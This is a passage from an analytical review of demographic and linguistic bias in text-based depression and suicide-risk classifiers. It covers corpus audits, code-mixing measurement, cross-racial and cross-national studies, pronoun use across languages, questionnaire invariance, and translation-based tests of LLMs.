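Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do worse on people of colour in general, but these numbers don't support a conclusion that broad. Women of colour have by far the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask, and the pattern for men of colour is nearly the reverse. Because the gap moves from one group to another between two overlapping corpora, a handful of people may account for much of it. The small published margins of error (0.013 either way for the score of 0.41) come from retraining the model on 100 random samples of the training users, so they probably don't capture the luck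 of which few users of colour were available for testing. The score of 0.76 for men of colour in CLPsych isn't evidence that the model works for Hispanic men, because its training data included none.

The team then tried to close the gap by changing the training data. Scores improved for everyone as they trained on larger, equal numbers from each group, but the model still made more errors on users of colour. Changing Multitask to the survey mix cut the gap between White men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.18, about half through better scores for men of colour and half through worse scores for White men. With equal groups the gap was 0.20, and nearly all of the narrowing came from White men's scores falling. The paper describes the equal version as considerably fairer. One of its two fairness measures, where 0 means no difference between groups, improved from 0.18 to 0.12, but the other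 only went from 0.13 to 0.12. Rebalancing a corpus can't add people who were never in it, and here it lowered accuracy for almost everyone else.

Differences in word use may explain some of the remaining gap. Earlier work on these corpora found that depressed users wrote "I" and "we" more often than others. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among users of colour in CLPsych or among men of colour in Multitask. A classifier that relies on this difference has little basis for identifying depression in these groups.

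Aguirre and colleagues audited race and gender in mainly English accounts, so their work bears on language only indirectly. A Hispanic man who tweeted half in Spanish could be missing because the language filter removed him, because the search for English disclosures missed him, or because he never visited a clinic for a diagnosis. The reason can't be determined from the corpus, and because the users were anonymised, the researchers couldn't check who lived in the United States.

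### How few authors report who took part

Aguirre and colleagues had to guess because the only demographic details that came with the corpora were age and gender, and software had guessed those too. Researchers who work with patients' own conversations often report no more. In *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023) reviewed 102 studies of therapy sessions, clinical interviews and online counselling, up to January 2023. Only 40 reported any demographic information about the people in them. English was the only language in 89. The other 13 covered Dutch, Hebrew, Cantonese, German, Italian, Mandarin and Polish, but no South Asian or African language. Most of the data came from the United States.

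The review excluded social media, medical records and papers not written in English, so it misses any work published only in Hindi or Portuguese. Some details are missing from the data because online counselling services often share anonymised logs. But clinics normally know their patients' ages and what language they speak, so one would expect studies of clinic patients to report both.

*Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* (Straw and Callison-Burch, 2020) reviewed 52 papers and found eight that discussed how a person's identity shapes their language. Two of the eight included a table of participants' demographics, and none of the 52 gave results by group.

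### Measuring code-mixing

A table of ages and genders wouldn't show how people mix languages. The code-mixing index does, for one message at a time:

100 × (1 − words in the main language ÷ all language-tagged words)

The main language is the one that supplies the most words. The count excludes emoji, numbers and names that belong to no language. A message in one language scores 0, and a message split evenly between two languages scores 50, the highest possible score for two.

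The sample message "mujhe bahut tension ho rahi hai, I can't sleep" has nine words. If *tension* counts as English, five words are Hindi and four are English, and the index is 100 × (1 − 5/9), or 44. If *tension* counts as Hindi, six words are Hindi and the index drops to 33. Reclassifying one loanword lowers the score by a quarter, so scores from different audits can be compared only if each audit states how it treated loanwords.

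Spelling can also affect how words are tagged. If the writer had typed *hai* as "he", a program that tags words by language could easily have taken it for the English pronoun. With *tension* also tagged as English, the message would have four Hindi words and five English ones. The index would still be 44, but the main language would be English, and the message might end up in an English corpus.

The index also ignores order. The sample message changes language at the comma and perhaps around *tension*, but it scores the same as a message that alternates almost word by word, which would probably be harder for software to process. An average for a whole corpus loses even more information. It is about 4 if one message in ten resembles the sample and the rest are plain English, and also about 4 if every message is English with one Hindi word in 23. Only the first corpus contains people who write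 Hinglish, so it is better to report the share of messages above some level, such as 20, alongside the average.

### Carrying out an audit

With access to a corpus, an outsider needs a spreadsheet, a population survey and a few hours from someone who reads each language.

The auditor begins by writing down whom the tool is for, because the choice of comparison group can decide the result. Aguirre and colleagues compared their corpora with depressed Twitter users, which is right for a tool that monitors Twitter, but for a tool in a public clinic it would leave out every patient who isn't on Twitter. Using India's internet users as the baseline causes a similar problem. A corpus that matched them exactly would include rural women at only two-thirds the rate of urban men, yet the auditor would report perfect coverage.

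The next step is to compare each language's share of the corpus with its share of the local population. In an invented district, half of adults speak Hindi at home, a quarter speak Santali, 15 per cent Bengali and 10 per cent Ho, another tribal language of the region. A developer has a corpus of data from 2,000 people for a screening tool there.

| Home language | Share of adults | People in corpus | Share of corpus | Ratio | Labelled depressed |
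|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 50% | 1,640 | 82% | 1.64 | 410 |
| Santali | 25% | 40 | 2% | 0.08 | 3 |
| Bengali | 15% | 320 | 16% | 1.07 | 64 |
| Ho | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is the group's share of the corpus divided by its share of the target population, so 1 means proportional coverage. For Santali speakers it is 0.08. Population shares usually come from a census, and India's latest published language figures date from 2011, so small differences from 1 mean little. Shares within the corpus are harder to get. The best method is to ask people what they speak at home. Where that is impossible, someone who reads the languages can classify a random sample of users. If software classifies them, the audit should give its error rate for each group, because a single overall accuracy figure, such as 82 per cent, hides errors on small groups.

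A group with a good ratio can still have too few cases to test a tool reliably. Bengali speakers have a ratio slightly above 1, but if the developer sets aside a fifth of the corpus for testing, the test set will include only about 13 depressed Bengali speakers. If the tool finds ten of them, its measured sensitivity is 77 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 50 and 92 per cent. Large groups are worth splitting too, since the 320 Bengali speakers might all come from one town.

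The next check is of the posts the language filter rejected. Suppose there are 50,000 of them. The auditor draws 200 at random and has them read by people who know the local languages in both romanised form and the usual scripts. If 30 are in a language the tool should serve, then about 15 per cent of the rejected posts, some 7,500, were wrongly rejected. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the real number is probably between 5,000 and 10,000. The posts the filter accepted need the same check, as the hand check in the Kazakh-Russian Telegram study showed. Rejected posts can't be checked if the developer has deleted them, so the check needs to be planned before collection starts.

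Finally, the auditor combines the categories and looks for empty cells. CLPsych's training data included men and Hispanic users, and separate counts of each would have looked thin but not alarming. The gap appeared only when Aguirre and colleagues counted Hispanic men. In the invented district, the auditor would combine home language with sex, age and whether people live in a town or a village. Merging small groups into a category such as "other" makes the cells look fuller and would hide the absence of Ho speakers. They would also be missing from any table of F1 scores, because calculating a score requires at least one case, so the audit has to list them with a count of zero.

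## Comparisons of how groups express distress

An audit can show that a corpus includes many people from a group, but not whether they express illness in the same words as other people, or in words at all. Testing this requires text from each group and a measure of illness that doesn't come from that text, such as a PHQ-9 score. Aguirre and colleagues lacked such a measure and had only self-disclosure labels for their Twitter users. The most careful study with an independent measure compares Black and White Americans who all wrote in English.

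### Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited Americans who filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, stated their race and shared their Facebook status updates. They removed people who had written fewer than 300 words, which left 2,121 participants, 438 of them Black. They then matched Black and White participants by age and gender, which left 868 people, half from each group. The median Black participant had written about 12,600 words and the median White participant about 14,300. The average PHQ-9 score was 7.4 on a scale of 0 to 27, which counts as mild depression.

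The familiar link between depression and frequent use of "I" held in the sample as a whole, but when the team split participants by race, use of "I" rose with depression only among White participants. Black participants used the word more overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. The team also looked at 23 topics (clusters of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative emotion. Five of them, including worthlessness and not belonging, tracked depression only among White participants. The team found no significant difference by race for the other 18.

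The team then trained one model on White participants' posts and another on Black participants' posts, and used each to estimate the PHQ-9 scores of people whose posts it hadn't been trained on. The models used words and short phrases, topics, and the categories of LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological groups such as sadness or family. The table gives the correlation (r) between estimated and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

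| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

At best, a model accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores (r²), which is modest for a screening tool. For Black users, both models account for under 2 per cent.

These results undercut developers' common assumption that a tool fails a group because the group is missing from the data, and that adding its members will fix the problem. The second model was trained on as many people as the first and nearly as many words, all written by Black users, yet it did no better on Black users than the first model, which was trained on none of them. Far more data might still help, since a few hundred people make a small training set, and Aguirre and colleagues' scores rose for every group as theirs grew. But a developer who recruits Santali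 speakers in proportion to their numbers can't assume that the tool will work for them.

Participants in the study stated their race, but the paper has no measure of who wrote in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use in some settings and not in others. Dialect may have affected the results. One of the five topics groups the string *i'ma* with *mess* and *wreck*, presumably because people typed "i'ma mess" for "I'm a mess". In African American English, *I'ma* usually means "I'm going to", and a program that counts strings can't tell the two apart. How much such collisions mattered is unknown, and the study provides no direct evidence about Chittagonian or Hinglish.

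### Whether Facebook was the right place to look

PNAS, the journal that published the study, ran two critical letters in July 2024. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued that public posts are the wrong place to look for signs of depression. People who post publicly worry about how others will judge them, and Black Americans, who also face racism, may well keep talk of illness for text messages, private conversations or therapy. De Freitas also pointed out that BERT, which the team tried as an alternative to word counts, was trained only on books and Wikipedia. Newer models have been trained on far more text written by Black people. De Freitas also noted that Black Americans differ a great deal in education, income and cultural identity.

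The objection about public posts is stronger than the one about BERT, and it applies to most of the field because so many mental health datasets come from social media. The correlations in the table come from word counts, and the BERT versions did slightly worse on Black users (0.104 and 0.058). BERT's age therefore can't explain the poor result, though a newer model might do better than both.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, asked why the model trained on Black users did better on White users than on Black ones, when models normally do best on the kind of text they learned from. The difference may be chance. The published significance levels imply about 434 people in each test group, which gives each correlation a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so 0.204 and 0.126 are not clearly different. The gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be explained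 by chance. Wang also thought the team should have fine-tuned BERT (adjusted the whole model to the task) instead of feeding its unchanged output into a simpler model.

Rai and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their paper offers two explanations, that "depression may not manifest in language" and that depression in Black people shows in signs they didn't examine, such as tone of voice or speaking rate. De Freitas treats the first as their main explanation. Rai and colleagues also list the use of Facebook posts as a weakness. In Penn Medicine's announcement of the research, Otto (2024) reports Rai's view that more data may be needed, or that stigma may keep the signs off social media. According to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the team re-ran the experiment many times because it suspected a mistake.

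In a later study, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) partly tested both letters by using interviews and a newer model. They used 189 interview transcripts from people who had filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm. They fine-tuned a relative of BERT, much as Wang recommended, and its sensitivity was 25 points lower for African American participants than for White ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, given between one and five example interviews in its instructions, did better overall and did best on African American participants, which fits De Freitas's guess. But only nine African American and three Hispanic participants were depressed, so the 25-point gap represents about two people.

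*Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025) found that some measures of recorded speech from people with psychosis tracked symptoms differently in White participants than in every other racial group.

### Depression classifiers across countries

Researchers compared national groups online for some years before anyone tested classifiers by national group. *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, 2018) compared the writing of 1,593 people with self-reported depression on 7 Cups of Tea, a peer-support site. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums* (Pendse, Niederhoffer and Sharma, 2019) found that mixing with others on an international forum didn't change people's use of clinical vocabulary, so differences between groups seem to persist online.

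Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, studied how such differences affect a classifier. They searched Twitter for English phrases such as "I am depressed" and used location tags to find users in seven countries where English is a first or official language. They read 1,556 of the accounts by hand, accepted 267 disclosures as genuine, and rejected remarks like "Manchester United lost the game, I'm depressed." They added 264 comparison users from the same countries, then tested models trained on two existing Twitter corpora: CLPsych, which Aguirre and colleagues had audited, and a larger one from 2017. The table shows the sensitivity of two of their four models.

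| Country | Depressed users | Word-count model trained on CLPsych | Neural model trained on the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45 | 53% | 95% |
| Australia | 31 | 61% | 93% |
| United States | 64 | 53% | 84% |
| South Africa | 35 | 45% | 71% |
| India | 19 | 10% | 68% |
| Nigeria | 15 | 13% | 33% |
| Philippines | 58 | 39% | 31% |

The neural model found 90 per cent of depressed users in the three richer countries and 48 per cent in the other four. All four models showed a gap in the same direction, so the gap is fairly solid, but the order of countries within it is not. Ali and colleagues conclude that every model struggled with users from Nigeria and India, yet the neural model found 13 of the 19 depressed users from India, and its F1 was higher for India (0.70) than for the United States (0.64). The paper's overall figure of 17 per cent for the word-count model in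 the four southern countries also looks wrong, because the country figures work out at 33 per cent.

Sensitivity alone exaggerates how well the neural model handled British users. The F1 scores imply that about 42 per cent of its British flags were false alarms, compared with roughly 30 per cent of its Filipino ones. The model was quicker to flag people in Britain, whether or not they were depressed. A lower threshold for Filipino users would therefore catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. Ali and colleagues don't report how well the model ranked people within each country, so it is hard to judge how far a new threshold could close the gap.

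Some of the missed users mixed languages. Ali and colleagues quote one misclassified post in which the writer says in English that they feel worthless, then wishes in Tagalog for a long holiday. They had meant to keep only English text, but Twitter's language detector let mixed posts through. They found no such posts in the three richer countries, so the results don't separate the effect of code-mixing from the effect of country. The test group also leaves out the people furthest from the training data. Everyone in it had disclosed depression with an English phrase, posted at least 20 times in English and switched on location tags. This excludes someone in Chennai who writes only in Tamil, and an English classifier would presumably do worse on her posts than on any in the table.

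### Indian users of Reddit

Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2024) examined the wording of posts in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*. Of the 4,185 people they found who posted in both Reddit's mental health forums and Indian ones such as r/mumbai or r/Kerala, they kept the 1,200 whom a location program also placed in India. The main comparison group was 1,200 users of the same mental health forums from elsewhere, matched by estimated age and gender. About 95 per cent of this group were in Western countries.

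The Indian users wrote more about college, exams and family, and asked for advice with phrases like "please help". The Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and drugs. Sadness was more typical of the Indian users, and anxiety of the Western users. The word "I" was associated with both groups, but three times as strongly with the Western one. A classifier that learned from Western posts to rely on "I", diagnoses and past troubles would have less evidence to use in a post from a student in Pune asking how to cope with an exam.

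This study labelled people by whether they had posted in a mental health forum and had no outside measure of illness, so it can't show which of these words go with being depressed. The forums ranged from r/depression to r/opiates, and choice of forum could account for some of the contrast, especially in talk about drugs. As a check, two clinical psychologists practising in India rated how often they saw each of the typically Indian topics in patients. Both rated 80 per cent of the top 20 topics as prevalent, but across all 109, at least one of them did so for only 56 per cent. The top topics they didn't recognise included video games and programming, which Rai and colleagues read as a possible sign of isolated young people who never reach a clinic, though it could as easily reflect who uses Reddit.

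A program could tell the Indian users from the rest with an AUC of 0.85, meaning it rated a random Indian user as more likely to be Indian than a random other user 85 per cent of the time. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that people in India express distress differently. But they had used the location program to identify the Indian users partly by their words, and "from india" was among the phrases that set those users apart, so much of the 0.85 may come from place names and local references. The sample was also young, mostly male and mostly English-writing, and more of them lived in Karnataka, home of Bengaluru's software industry, than in any other state.

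### Counting "I" in languages that leave it out

Software developed on English text treats "I" as a sign of self-focus and hence of possible depression, but many languages let speakers omit the pronoun. The Turkish for "I can't sleep" is one word, *uyuyamıyorum*, in which the ending *-um* means "I". *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026), a study of Turkish adolescents, found no link between the number of first-person words and depression scores. The paper suggests that the count may measure something else in Turkish, since speakers often include the pronoun for emphasis or contrast.

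Korean also lets speakers drop pronouns. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no significant association between the use of "I" and severity in the speech of Korean patients with bipolar disorder, and suggests dropped pronouns as one reason. Another possible reason is that everyone in the sample was already ill. In Romania, where the language also allows dropped pronouns, depressed patients used "we" more often than "I", according to the editorial *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* (2024).

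Results on the use of "I" in Chinese depend on the setting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms used "I" more when recalling bad memories. On the social platform Weibo, *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023) found that the word contributed little to detecting depression, partly because depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence. People probably use fuller sentences when recounting a memory for a researcher than when writing a quick post.

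Translating Chinese into English can restore pronouns that the Chinese leaves out. For *MATCHA*, a dataset of Weibo posts, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM translate posts into English and then counted words with the English LIWC. The rate of "I" was 7.5 percentage points higher in posts to depression communities than in the control group's posts, and 3.7 points higher in the same users' ordinary posts. But the LLM had to guess the subject wherever the Chinese omitted it. The control users also came from searches for words like "breakfast" and "shopping", and posts on such topics contain fewer personal disclosures.

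Hindi grammar also makes references to the self harder to count. The Hindi half of the sample message, "mujhe bahut tension ho rahi hai", reads word for word "to me much tension is happening". An English dictionary won't count *mujhe* ("to me"). If the writer goes on to *neend nahi aa rahi* ("sleep isn't coming"), that sentence doesn't mention the sufferer at all. But grammar can't be the only problem, because Black Americans in the Facebook study wrote in English and used "I" freely, and still showed no link between the word and depression.

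### Idioms of distress and bodily complaints

A phrase can defeat a tool for quite different reasons, and three that people use in Bangladesh and India need three different remedies.

*Tension* is an English word, but the women in Weaver's study used it for several complaints at once, so no single PHQ-9 question corresponds to it. People also use it casually, as in the everyday Hindi phrase *tension mat lo* (literally "don't take tension"), which means "don't worry about it". A crisis detector that flags the word will raise many false alarms, while one that ignores it will miss the most common word these women used for their state. Only context can distinguish these uses, which requires either labelled examples from people who talk this way or a chatbot that asks what the person means.

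The PHQ-9 has no question about heartbeat or chest pain, so it doesn't count complaints like *buk dhorfor kore* ("my heart races"). Suppose a woman with a racing heart also sleeps badly and feels exhausted nearly every day (3 points each), has little appetite more than half the time (2 points) and admits to low mood on several days (1 point). She scores 9, just under the usual cut-off of 10. Weaver's study can't show how often this happens, because everyone in it had already scored in the range for likely depression. A tool shouldn't simply count a racing heart as depression either, since it may be a sign of heart disease.

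The Rohingya phrase *gum zai no-fara* means insomnia, which the PHQ-9 asks about, so a good word list would be enough to interpret it.

A common claim in psychiatry is that depressed people in Asia report bodily symptoms and Westerners report emotional ones. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence for this claim, including a comparison in which 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients came to the clinic with bodily symptoms, against 13 per cent of White Australians. The usual explanation is stigma, since a patient can mention fatigue or pain without being taken for mentally ill. Sakai and colleagues also note that the pattern may depend on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires, and that it may not hold for less typical bodily symptoms.

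They then tested whether LLMs reproduce the pattern. They told five models to answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14 that included five bodily ones. In English, only three of the 30 combinations of model and prompt gave the Asian personas more bodily symptoms than the Western ones. Random choices would have done so about half the time, so the models slightly tended to show the opposite pattern, although most of the differences were tiny. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi improved the match in 15 of the 30 combinations, but worsened it in all of GPT-4o's. The models repeatedly chose tiredness and low mood for every nationality. In English they almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because of safety training.

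The experiment had no patients in it, so it can't show whether the claim about Asian patients is true. Four of the models were also small, and all five are now old. The experiment does show that telling models like these a user's nationality is a poor way to adapt them. Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries. The Reddit comparison suggests that nationality alone is a poor basis for this, because Indian users there mentioned pain and sickness less than Western users did. Young Indians writing in English on an anonymous forum describe distress differently from patients in an Indian clinic.

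### Whether a PHQ-9 score means the same in translation

Any comparison that relies on a questionnaire assumes that it works the same way in each group. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. It means that two people with equally severe depression have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A common test treats each answer as

answer = a + b × severity + noise

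where *a* is the question's baseline and *b* is how steeply answers rise with severity. Researchers estimate both in each group and compare them. If *b* matches, a link between scores and something else, such as use of "I", means the same thing in both groups. Comparing the scores themselves, or using one cut-off for everybody, requires *a* to match as well. (PHQ-9 answers have only four levels, so in practice researchers often estimate the thresholds between levels in place of *a*.)

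One word in a translated questionnaire can make scores incomparable between groups. Suppose the Bengali question on low mood used *biṣaṇṇatā*, the clinical term that Weaver's interviewees hardly knew. An English speaker might answer 2, while an equally depressed Bengali speaker who doesn't recognise the word answers 0. If their other answers match, their totals might be 11 and 9, and a cut-off of 10 would identify only the English speaker as depressed. A classifier trained on those scores would reproduce the error. Scores can also overstate depression. Farm labourers who are tired every evening will score higher on the question about energy than office workers with the same mood.

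In the Facebook study, Rai and colleagues cite two studies, one of college students and one using national health survey data, that found the PHQ-9 measures depression equivalently across racial groups in the United States. Noise in the questionnaire could still have weakened the correlations for Black participants. But a correlation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so for noise alone to lower it from 0.392 to 0.132, the PHQ-9 would have to be about a ninth as reliable among Black participants as among White ones, which would mean nearly random answers.

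American results of this kind don't apply to a Bengali or Santali translation. Each version needs its own test, with at least a few hundred people answering in each language. Checking a translation against clinicians' ratings is useful but can't replace that test. For example, the review *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (2025) lists a Thai study that used both the PHQ-9 and a clinician-rated scale with 80 people, half of them depressed. Such a study can show whether the form finds depressed Thai speakers, but not whether a score of 10 means the same in Thai as in English, because nobody in it answered in English. Sakai and colleagues also point out that the clinicians' criteria aren't neutral, since the American diagnostic manual grew out of Western practice.

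### Language, culture, platform and stigma

MATCHA shows how hard it is to explain why two groups differ. Jin and colleagues compared their Weibo dataset with an English one from Twitter, covering users linked to depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. For each of 73 LIWC categories, they calculated how much more or less each group used those words than the control group on the same platform, then checked which groups had similar profiles. Depressed Weibo users resembled Weibo users with other disorders more than they resembled depressed Twitter users. The groups also clustered mainly by platform in their posting hours, symptoms and life events.

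Some of this clustering comes from the method. All four Weibo groups share one control group, so any oddity in the controls shifts all four profiles in the same direction. The controls were found by searching for everyday words, including "breakfast", "hot pot", "snacks", "music" and "travel". As expected with such controls, the Weibo groups seemed to write less about food and leisure than the Twitter groups did. Some users also belong to more than one disorder group. Jin and colleagues say that their design can't separate culture from platform, language, sampling and demographics.

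The other comparisons hold more things constant, though none holds everything.

| Comparison | Measure of illness | Same for both groups | Also differed, or may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, Facebook | PHQ-9 | Platform, country, language | Dialect, stigma, willingness to post |
| Ali and colleagues, Twitter | Disclosure, checked by hand | Platform, mostly English text | Code-mixing, stigma, who tags their location |
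| Rai and colleagues, Reddit | Posting in a mental health forum | Platform, mostly English text | Choice of forum, stigma, first language |
| Jin and colleagues, Weibo and Twitter | Disclosure, found by software | Disorder named | Platform, language, country, control group |

Signs of depression can vary by platform, even within one country and language. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018) found, in a very small sample, that Facebook users who were more depressed posted more often, but it found no such link among Twitter users. Signs can also vary by task, as *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (2025) found when it compared eight kinds of writing and speaking. Only three showed significant links between symptoms and language. If a marker does not appear among Bengali speakers, the task may therefore be the reason.

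Stigma is the hardest of the four to isolate because it keeps words out of the data. If Indian students avoid the word "depression" in public, their posts will look like those of people who aren't ill or whose culture describes distress differently. Private text from the same people and a clinician's assessment would help to tell these cases apart.

To separate the effect of language from other influences, researchers can ask bilingual people to describe the same weeks of their lives in both languages, in random order and with the same prompt. Because the person, the illness and most of the stigma stay the same, any remaining difference comes mostly from the language. This works only for people fluent in both languages. In Jharkhand, it would include Santali speakers with years of schooling in Hindi but exclude those who speak only Santali, who are already the least likely to be in any corpus.

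## Controlled tests that change only the language

A software test doesn't need bilingual volunteers, who are hard to find. The tester gives the same model one message in two or more languages and compares the answers. The meaning and the correct label don't change, so any difference in the answers should come from the language.

Suppose a tester has 200 messages from people at risk of suicide, each in both English and Hindi. A crisis detector flags both versions of 150 messages, only the English version of 30, only the Hindi version of 10, and neither version of the last 10. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent in English and 80 per cent in Hindi. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the 40 messages with different results, since (30 − 10) ÷ 200 is 10 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 4 and 16 points. Reading those 40 messages is the quickest way to find out what went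 wrong.

### How translation gets in the way

A person or program has to produce the second version of each test message. Take the English message "I'm so stressed that I can't sleep". A careful translator might write *main bahut tanaav mein hoon aur mujhe neend nahi aati*. The Hindi is correct, but few people in Delhi would type it. They would be more likely to write something like *bahut tension hai yaar, neend nahi aa rahi*, with the English loanword "tension", no "I" and improvised spelling. A model that handles the careful translation may still fail on the messages people actually send.

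These tests cover dialects less well because translation software mostly produces the standard variety. A test machine-translated from English into Bengali, for example, contains no Chittagonian. Translating real Chittagonian into standard Bengali before the test also removes the dialect.

The direction of translation affects what a test can show. Translating out of English produces tidy text in the other language, which probably makes the gap between languages look smaller than it is, unless the translation is bad enough to make it look larger. Translating into English keeps the original speakers' words for comparison, but the translator's mistakes can make the English version harder for a model to interpret, and tidying up muddled sentences can make it easier. Comparing a text with its back-translation measures the damage done by translation software but shows little about how well a model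 handles the language, because both versions are in the same language.

### Eight datasets translated and translated back

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, ran this last kind of test on eight public datasets, four about depression and four about suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The team used Meta's NLLB model to translate every post into English and back, then asked seven LLMs to classify both versions. The LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them all. The team tried plain instructions, instructions with five examples, and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step.

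The table shows how much F1 fell on the back-translated posts for five of the models when the models reasoned step by step. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much of the original wording remained after back-translation. It is unreliable for Thai because Thai doesn't put spaces between words.

| Dataset | BLEU | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2 Flash | R1 14B | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
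| Portuguese, suicide | 70 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Russian, depression | 51 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Bengali, depression | 41 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Thai, depression | 32 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Arabic, depression | 16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Spanish, suicide | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Thai, suicide | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
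| Arabic, suicide | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In Raihan and colleagues' results, the loss depends on the model and hardly at all on the language. They conclude instead that it varies by language, with little change for Portuguese, Russian and Bengali and sharper drops for Spanish and Arabic. But GPT-4o lost 0.07 both on Portuguese, their example of a small loss (0.94 to 0.87), and on Spanish (0.84 to 0.77).

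The measured drop is also far too regular. The Spanish dataset has 1,068 posts, so even if translation did exactly the same damage everywhere, chance alone would move the drop by about 0.01 either way. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drop by the same amount across eight datasets that differ widely in size and translation quality. The only exceptions among the other three models are in Bengali, and the Bengali row seems to contain a copying error, because on the original posts all seven models have identical scores with five examples and with step-by-step reasoning. The paper's text also gives Claude's Bengali result as a slight gain, from 0.84 to 0.85, while the tables show a fall from 0.91 to 0.85.

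The paper doesn't explain the pattern. A mistake in processing the scores or assembling the tables could have produced it. The team has published its code, so someone could check. With plain instructions the drops are less uniform, but GPT-4o's largest loss (0.10) is on Portuguese, the best of the eight translations. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results can't support the claim that translation harms some languages more than others. Its estimate of the average loss is also doubtful.

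The scores on the original posts are less suspect, and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on every dataset. But the eight datasets differ in task, platform and labelling, so a higher score in Arabic than in Spanish doesn't mean the model understands Arabic better.

### English posts in translation

Some teams use translation to create test data where none exists. In *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs*, Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos (2024) used LLMs to translate English social media posts into Turkish, French, Portuguese, German, Greek and Finnish, and then to grade them by severity. On 3,553 posts about depression, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 across four severity grades of 0.27 in both English and German and 0.21 in Turkish.

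The low English score matters more than the variation between languages that Skianis and colleagues stress, because a model that grades so badly in English leaves little room for a language gap to appear. In a test on 500 posts about suicide, 45 posts reported an attempt. The older GPT-3.5 classified none of those 45 correctly in English and about two in German. It placed roughly 360 of the 500 English posts in a milder category called "indicator". OpenAI has since replaced both models.

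Like the machine-made Hinglish posts on suicide, the Turkish version of this dataset doesn't contain speakers' own words. A classifier that does well on it might still miss people who talk about illness in other terms.

### Invented patients

An LLM can also simulate the patients. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, started with 12 fictional characters that earlier researchers had written in English and validated clinically. Each had a life history, symptoms and a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. They changed only the characters' nationality and language, creating American, Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi versions who spoke English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali, respectively. GPT-4o-mini then played a therapist and interviewed each character five times.

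A separate LLM read the interviews of two characters at a time, without their scores, and judged which character was more depressed. Twelve characters make 66 pairs per language. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, excluding pairs that the LLM called a tie.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 95 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 94 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
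| DeepSeek-R1-8B (2025) | 98 | 85 | 67 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 89 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 84 | 76 | 65 | 45 |

Llama's 45 per cent in Bengali is slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The published error rates imply that it called 11 of the 66 pairs ties and got 25 of the other 55 right, two or three fewer than guessing would give on average, so it was probably guessing. Most of its errors were large, with 23 of the 30 confusing characters from different severity categories.

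Every judge did best in English, but the gaps for the two stronger models were small. GPT-4o-mini got 63 of the 66 pairs right in English and 61 in Bengali. The pairs also aren't independent. Each character appears in 11 of them, so one badly written interview could spoil several comparisons. Xu and Abdullah ran no significance tests.

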